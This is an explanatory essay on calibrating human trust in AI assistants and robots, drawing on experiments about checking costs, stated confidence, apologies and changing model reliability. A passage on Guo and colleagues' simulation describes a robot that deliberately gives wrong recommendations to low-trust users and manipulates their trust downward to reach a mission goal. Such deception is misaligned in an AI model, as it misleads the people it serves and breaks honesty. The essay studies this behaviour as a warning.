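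New users also change average behavior. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) examined conversations with Bing Copilot and those in WildChat, a collection of chatbot logs. Overall use changed substantially, although individual users changed little. Much of the trend came from people who joined later and behaved differently from the start. If a company's users overrode an AI less often each month, the company could easily mistake a change in who was using it for growing trust.

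Following the same people avoids part of the problem. In *Missing Pieces* (2024), researchers did this outside the laboratory by giving gig drivers a tool that recommended work schedules and estimated earnings, and measuring their trust in it repeatedly. A similar study of reactions to errors would also have to keep surveying drivers after they stopped using the tool, because the people who react most strongly to a mistake are likely to be among the first to stop.

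## What the differences mean for calibrating reliance on AI

Someone who gives up on a tool after one mistake, or keeps it but checks everything it produces, may be overreacting or may be right, depending on how often the tool errs and how serious its errors are. Knowing that a person is a disbeliever or an oscillator is therefore not enough to determine how much they should rely on a particular system.

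### When checking pays

Suppose an accounts clerk uses an AI assistant to read invoices. Checking one of its answers takes a minute and always reveals an error if there is one. An error that slips through takes ten minutes to put right later. Checking saves time when

(1 − reliability) × cost of an error > cost of a check

With these times, checking and not checking take equally long on average when the assistant is right 90% of the time. If it is right 70% of the time, an unchecked answer loses the clerk three minutes on average, so the clerk should check every answer. If it is right 95% of the time, the average loss is half a minute, so the clerk should check only answers where something looks wrong.

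The table gives the minutes lost per 100 invoices. The middle rows use the shares of trials that Bayesian decision makers and disbelievers checked in Chung and Yang's experiment.

| Share of answers the clerk checks | Assistant right 70% of the time | Assistant right 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 300 | 50 |
| 51% (like a Bayesian decision maker) | 198 | 76 |
| 78% (like a disbeliever) | 144 | 89 |
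| All | 100 | 100 |

Both clerks in the middle rows check too little with the 70% assistant, and the one who checks like a disbeliever loses 54 fewer minutes than the other. With the 95% assistant, both check too much, and the clerk who checks like a disbeliever loses about 13 minutes more.

Different numbers would move the threshold. If an uncaught error took 100 minutes to fix, the clerk should check any assistant that is right less than 99% of the time. If instead a check took two minutes, the threshold would drop to 80%, and if one-minute checks caught only four errors in five, it would be 87.5%. People differ in how fast and how well they check, which is a good reason for them to rely on the same system to different degrees, but a trust rating doesn't measure either skill.

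People with badly miscalibrated trust can still act correctly, because an error in trust leads to a wrong decision only when it puts someone on the wrong side of the threshold for checking. Suppose each clerk checks whenever their trust is below 0.90. Under Chung and Yang's published average weights, long-run trust in the 70% assistant stays well below that for both the Bayesian decision maker and the disbeliever, so both keep checking, as they should. With the 95% assistant, the disbeliever's long-run trust is 0.56, so they never stop checking. The Bayesian decision maker's is 0.96, so they do stop, but only after about 740 invoices, because the published starting values carry so much weight. These averages don't describe real individuals.

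People may not weigh payoffs in this way at all. In *Modeling Human Trust and Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Li, Lu and Yin (2023) asked 245 people to judge from 20 short profiles whether each person earned more than $50,000 a year. An AI advised them and was right on 15 of the profiles. Participants earned 10 points for a correct answer, and for a wrong one some lost 5 points and others lost 20. The study compared two models of when people accepted the advice. In one, people estimate the AI's accuracy from its recent record and weigh the payoffs. The other, in which a hidden level of trust changes with experience and drives people's choices, predicted their decisions better.

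Li and colleagues also found that trust was steadier when the penalty was higher. The penalty should not have affected whose answer people used, because there was nothing to check and the best choice was always the answer more likely to be right. Telling people a system's reliability and the consequences of its errors may therefore not be enough to change what they do.

### What checking cost the disbelievers

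In Chung and Yang's experiment, the scoring discouraged participants from checking the detector, even though it was wrong in about a third of trials. Each trial offered up to 10 points for tracking and only 5 for detection, and every switch between the two displays took half a second. Disbelievers scored 133 fewer tracking points than Bayesian decision makers, or about 5 points for each extra trial they checked. A check could gain at most 5 detection points, and only when the detector was wrong.

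The likely gain from checking the photographs also depended on the signal. Suppose a participant who just follows an alert presses the button after one second, and one who looks at the photographs first presses it after four. Reporting a real threat earns 4.5 points after one second and 3 after four, because the score falls with time. Correctly doing nothing earns 5 points, and a wrong answer earns none. The table gives the average detection points that a check would add if the participant reads the photographs correctly.

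| Detector's reliability | Gain from checking a "Danger" alert | Gain from checking a "Clear" signal |
|---|---|---|
| 62% | 3.8 | 0.1 |
| 66% | 2.0 | 0.4 |
| 70% | 0.7 | 0.8 |

If each check lowered the tracking score by 5 points, none of these checks was worthwhile, and the Bayesian decision makers also checked far too often. That estimate is uncertain, because Chung and Yang did not tell participants how often to check, and disbelievers may have been worse at tracking for other reasons. They also chose the points so that gains on one task would offset losses on the other.

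When each check deducted 2 points, participants with the 62% reliable detector should have checked the alerts and accepted the "Clear" signals. That condition had only 44 alerts, so anyone who checked 78 trials must have checked at least 34 "Clear" signals, nearly all of which were right. Such a person needed to trust only the "Clear" signals more, so advice to trust the detector more would have been too broad.

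### Prompts and group models

Chung and Yang call for calibration methods tailored to disbelievers and better prediction models for oscillators. One proposal is to give likely disbelievers extra prompts to use a system known to be reliable, and to give likely Bayesian decision makers extra protection against overtrust when a system is unreliable. Adapting to both the person and the system is sensible, but nobody has yet tested the proposal on people sorted by how they update their trust, and the questionnaire meant to identify these groups in advance has not been shown to work on new users.

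A system could prompt people without knowing their type. If the clerk has checked the last 100 answers and found two errors, the assistant could point this out and mention how long the checks took. If the clerk has checked nothing for a month, it could suggest checking a few answers. Because the prompts depend on what the clerk does, a Bayesian decision maker who checks too much would also get one.

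Williams and colleagues sorted people by how their trust changed, and some of their group models performed better than individual ones, but they tested only predictions. They did not build a system that adjusts its own behaviour to guide a supervisor's trust towards an appropriate level, which they leave to future work.

Such a system would also need to determine how much trust is appropriate. A model may correctly predict that a supervisor's trust is about to fall by 10 points, but whether the system should prevent this depends on how well the robots are working. If they have begun to miss survivors, the supervisor should trust them less.

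### Stated confidence

Telling users how confident a system is in each answer can help them decide which answers to check. *Clustering Behavior to Recognize Subjective Beliefs in Human-Agent Teams* (Pynadath, Wang and colleagues, 2018) tested this with students at a US military college. Of the 73 students recruited, 61 completed eight simulated missions, each with a different robot. In each mission, the robot told them whether each of 15 buildings was safe, and it was wrong about three. The students decided whether to put on protective gear, which took time.

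Four of the eight robots also reported their confidence. In one mission, the robot reported 63% confidence in each of its three wrong assessments and at least 86% in the others. A participant could therefore avoid every mistake by ignoring recommendations with a confidence below 80%.

Participants made all 15 decisions correctly on about 44% of missions when recommendations came with a stated confidence, and on none when they didn't. On another 12% of the missions with stated confidence, they ignored every recommendation below 90% confidence, which meant rejecting some correct warnings.

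Pynadath and colleagues sorted people by how they followed advice rather than how they updated trust. Eleven participants made no mistakes on any of the four missions where the advice came with a stated confidence. Ten made at least one mistake on every such mission and fit none of the common patterns. Three never put on the gear, perhaps because they disliked waiting. Someone whose confidence cutoff is too strict could learn a better one, but more information about confidence probably wouldn't help the three who never wore the gear.

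The study also suggests that it would be hard to recognise someone's reaction to an error from their behaviour alone. The researchers predicted each person's questionnaire answers from those of the participants who had acted most like them. For the question of whether the robot was capable, this method was more accurate than a prediction based on everyone for about 84% of participants. It was more accurate for only 69% when the question was how much trust they had lost after noticing an error, one of the lower results among the 43 questions.

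Stated confidence helps only if it reflects accuracy, although people can learn to correct for some kinds of misleading confidence. If the stated confidence is accurate, a display could show it only when it might change what the user should do. In the invoice example, the assistant would flag only answers with less than a 90% chance of being right. The cutoff would depend on how much harm errors do and how much effort checks take, and would be the same for every type of user.

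### Apologies and other messages after an error

Kox, Siegling and Kerstholt (2022), in *Trust Development in Military and Civilian Human–Agent Teams*, tested apologies as well as stated uncertainty. Participants watched videos of a search through two abandoned houses, with a different drone advising them in each. Halfway through each search, the drone said the way was clear, but the searcher then came upon a thief or a smoking bomb. For half the participants, the drone then explained which sensor had failed and said it was sorry. In one of the two houses, the drone stated how certain it was about each piece of advice, and it gave 70% for the advice that turned out to be wrong.

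Among 64 civilians, average trust on a six-point scale fell from 4.45 to 2.73 after the drone's error. It then recovered by 0.80 points with an apology and 0.34 without one. Trust after the error was 0.43 points higher if the drone had stated its certainty. Among 65 military participants, trust fell from 4.19 to 2.71, but neither the apology nor the stated certainty significantly affected its fall or recovery. Stated certainty raised overall trust in both groups.

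Some of the military participants later said they would normally admit a mistake by saying "I was wrong", and that "I am sorry" was uncommon. This is a plausible reason for the apology to work less well for them. However, Kox and colleagues analysed the groups separately, and a significant effect in only one group doesn't prove that the groups differ. The military participants were also all men and somewhat older on average. The study didn't sort participants by how they update trust, so it can't show whether an apology would steady an oscillator's trust or raise a disbeliever's.

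The two kinds of message also give the user different information. Advice given with 70% certainty should be wrong three times in ten, so it is reasonable to lose less trust in the drone when it errs. An apology provides no evidence that the next advice will be better. Participants gave their final rating before they knew whether the drone's next advice was right, so they had regained some trust without seeing any improvement in its accuracy. Kox and colleagues say that the aim should not be to maximise trust.

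In Pynadath and colleagues' experiment, half of the robots admitted their mistakes and promised to update their algorithms after the mission. This made no clear difference for most people. Three participants made no mistakes with the two robots that stated their confidence but did not acknowledge errors, and made mistakes with the two that did both. About 36 people succeeded on some but not all of their four missions, which can happen in 14 ways. Each pattern would occur in two or three people by chance, so these three are not evidence that acknowledging errors harms a particular group of people.

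Messages can also move trust in the wrong direction. In a small online experiment by Perkins, Rezaei Khavas and Robinette (2021), reported in *Trust Calibration and Trust Respect*, people played ten rounds of a search game with a robot. At the end of each round, they decided whether to accept the robot's finds before seeing whether these would help or hurt the team's score. One robot always lost points. After the third round it began to apologise and promise to do better, and the number of people accepting its finds rose from 10 to 18. Another robot always gained points but warned that it would be inaccurate in the next round, and the number accepting its finds fell from 23 to 13.

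Perkins and colleagues conclude that such messages reliably move trust in the intended direction. In both cases, though, the message moved reliance away from what the robot's performance justified. After two rounds, participants were ignoring the messages.

### Systems that plan around a user's trust

A system can also base its recommendations partly on the user's trust. Guo, Shi and Yang (2021), in *Reverse Psychology in Trust-Aware Human-Robot Interaction*, simulated a robot that does this. At each of 15 sites, the robot recommends either wearing heavy protective gear or going without. The simulated person's trust follows the Beta model, with a success weight of 10 and a failure weight of 20. The probability that they accept each recommendation equals their trust.

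The researchers make one of two assumptions about what the person does otherwise. Under the disuse assumption, the person ignores the robot and relies on their own rough estimate of the danger. Under the reverse psychology assumption, the person does the opposite of what the robot recommends.

The second assumption gives the robot a reason to deceive. Suppose trust is 0.33 and the robot is almost sure that a site is dangerous. The person will wear the gear with a probability of 0.33 if the robot recommends it and 0.67 if the robot recommends going without, so the wrong recommendation protects them better. The wrong recommendation also counts as a failure. If α is 50 and β is 100, trust falls to 50/170, or 0.29, which makes the same deception more effective at the next site. In the simulation, a robot designed only to get the best mission result deliberately drove low trust even lower.

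Guo and colleagues then added a bonus for recommendations likely to raise trust. The bonus, which shrinks as the mission goes on, prevented most of the manipulation, but the robot still gave deceptive advice at the last site if trust was low. The table gives the average combined loss of health and time over 10,000 simulated missions for a person who starts with trust of 0.33 and works with a robot that detects threats accurately.

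| What the robot assumes a distrustful person does | What the person really does | Loss without the bonus | Loss with the bonus | Final trust without and with the bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The opposite | The opposite | 768 | 833 | 0.22, 0.35 |
| The opposite | Uses own judgement | 809 | 763 | 0.22, 0.35 |
| Uses own judgement | The opposite | 878 | 877 | 0.48, 0.48 |
| Uses own judgement | Uses own judgement | 711 | 713 | 0.48, 0.48 |

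When the robot correctly expected the opposite, the bonus increased the loss by 65 points, so honest advice led to worse results. The increase was only 3 points for people who began with trust of 0.67. Without the bonus, wrong assumptions about the person added about 100 points to the loss in either direction.

These simulations had no human participants, and the evidence Guo and colleagues cite for reverse psychology comes from research on how people treat each other. Real users may rarely do the opposite of what a robot recommends. None of the common patterns that Pynadath and colleagues found consisted of doing this.

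The example is still a useful warning, because the robot manipulated people though nobody designed it to. It needed only a model of trust, a model of behaviour and a goal that didn't include honesty. It deceived the people who had low trust, so disbelievers would be the most exposed.

Giving a robot a bonus for trust can create a different problem. If a site has a 20% chance of a deadly threat, recommending the gear is sensible, but four times out of five the person will find no threat and may trust the robot less. If the bonus is large enough, the robot would earn more reward by recommending going without the gear. Guo and colleagues cite an earlier experiment with human participants in which maximising trust did not necessarily improve the team's performance.

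### The case for and against adapting to the user

The main argument for adapting displays to each user is that people respond differently to the same information. Given identical confidence figures, some of the military students made no mistakes and others made mistakes on every mission, so no single display is likely to suit everyone. Adaptation might also spare experienced users explanations they no longer need.

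However, a company that earns money when people use its product has a reason to prompt disbelievers and leave overtrusting users alone. In the invoice example, persuading a clerk to check 30 fewer answers per 100 saves 15 minutes with the 95% assistant but wastes 60 minutes with the 70% one. Prompting people to rely on a system more is therefore hard to justify unless its reliability is known and it also prompts them to rely on it less when it performs badly.

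Personality profiling makes this more troubling. A questionnaire that identifies anxious people with low expectations of automation could help a designer explain a system to them, or help a company wear down their resistance. These people may also have good reasons for doubt unrelated to their personality. The profile may also be wrong, as many of the labels from Chung and Yang's decision tree probably were.

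Adapting to behaviour avoids some of these problems, because people can inspect and dispute a record of which answers they checked more easily than a personality score. It can still be manipulative if the system hides what it is doing. One reasonable test is whether the prompt would still work if the user knew why they were seeing it. The clerk could read "you found two errors in your last 100 checks" and agree or disagree with the suggestion to check less. The deceptive robot would fail, because its advice works only if the person doesn't know it is meant to make them do the opposite.

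### AI with uneven and changing reliability

The laboratory detectors had a fixed overall reliability, but current AI models can answer one question correctly and fail on a very similar one. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions came in groups of four that were closely related. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but their average score was 85.8% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and related questions.

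Much of that drop is arithmetic, because four independent answers that each have a 97% chance of being right have only an 89% chance of all being right. But the scattered failures are still a problem for users. They make one correct answer much weaker evidence that a model can handle similar questions than it would be if the failures were confined to a few groups of questions that the model always got wrong. Kelly and colleagues chose questions on which a failure would be surprising, so their error rates don't apply to ordinary use.

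The errors also depended on the kind of task, with 73% of wrong answers involving visual perception. Suppose the clerk's assistant is right on 99% of typed invoices and 79% of photographed ones, and one invoice in five is a photograph, so it is right on 95% overall. A careful clerk who keeps one running estimate will settle near 95%, stop checking and lose 50 minutes per 100 invoices. A clerk who keeps a separate estimate for each type will check only the photographs and lose 28 minutes. If the second clerk rated their trust after every invoice, the ratings would rise and fall with the type of invoice, and a researcher might mistake some of this for oscillation.

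Providers also replace their models often, which breaks the Beta model's assumption of constant reliability. Suppose the clerk begins with one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, gives successes and failures equal weight, and has seen 190 right answers and 10 wrong ones. Their trust is 0.95. If a new version is right only 80% of the time, their trust will take about 92 more invoices to fall below 0.90, and they should have been checking all of those invoices. The delay is even longer when a model improves. After 200 answers from a model that is 80% accurate, the clerk would need about 300 answers from one that is 97% accurate before their trust reached 0.90.

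Someone who gives more weight to recent events would notice both changes sooner. With a constant learning rate of 5%, their trust in the model that got worse would fall from 0.95 to 0.90 after about eight invoices on average. But they would also start checking a stable model whenever it happened to make two errors close together. Large swings in trust may be less of a disadvantage with a system that changes every few months than with one that never changes.

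Errors that go unnoticed can mislead even someone who updates carefully. Suppose an assistant is right 80% of the time, and the clerk checks a quarter of its answers and counts every unchecked answer as correct. The clerk will notice only a quarter of the errors, so the assistant will seem to be right 95% of the time and checking will seem unnecessary. Someone who checks 78% of the answers, as the disbelievers did, will estimate its accuracy at 84%. Disbelievers who keep using a system can therefore judge its accuracy better than people who trust it more.

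The clerk could avoid this bias by checking a random sample of answers and counting only those. Twenty checks take 20 minutes. The chance of finding three or more errors in 20 answers is about 8% if the model is right 95% of the time, and about 79% if it is right 80% of the time. The clerk would need a separate sample for photographs, and new samples whenever the provider replaced the model.
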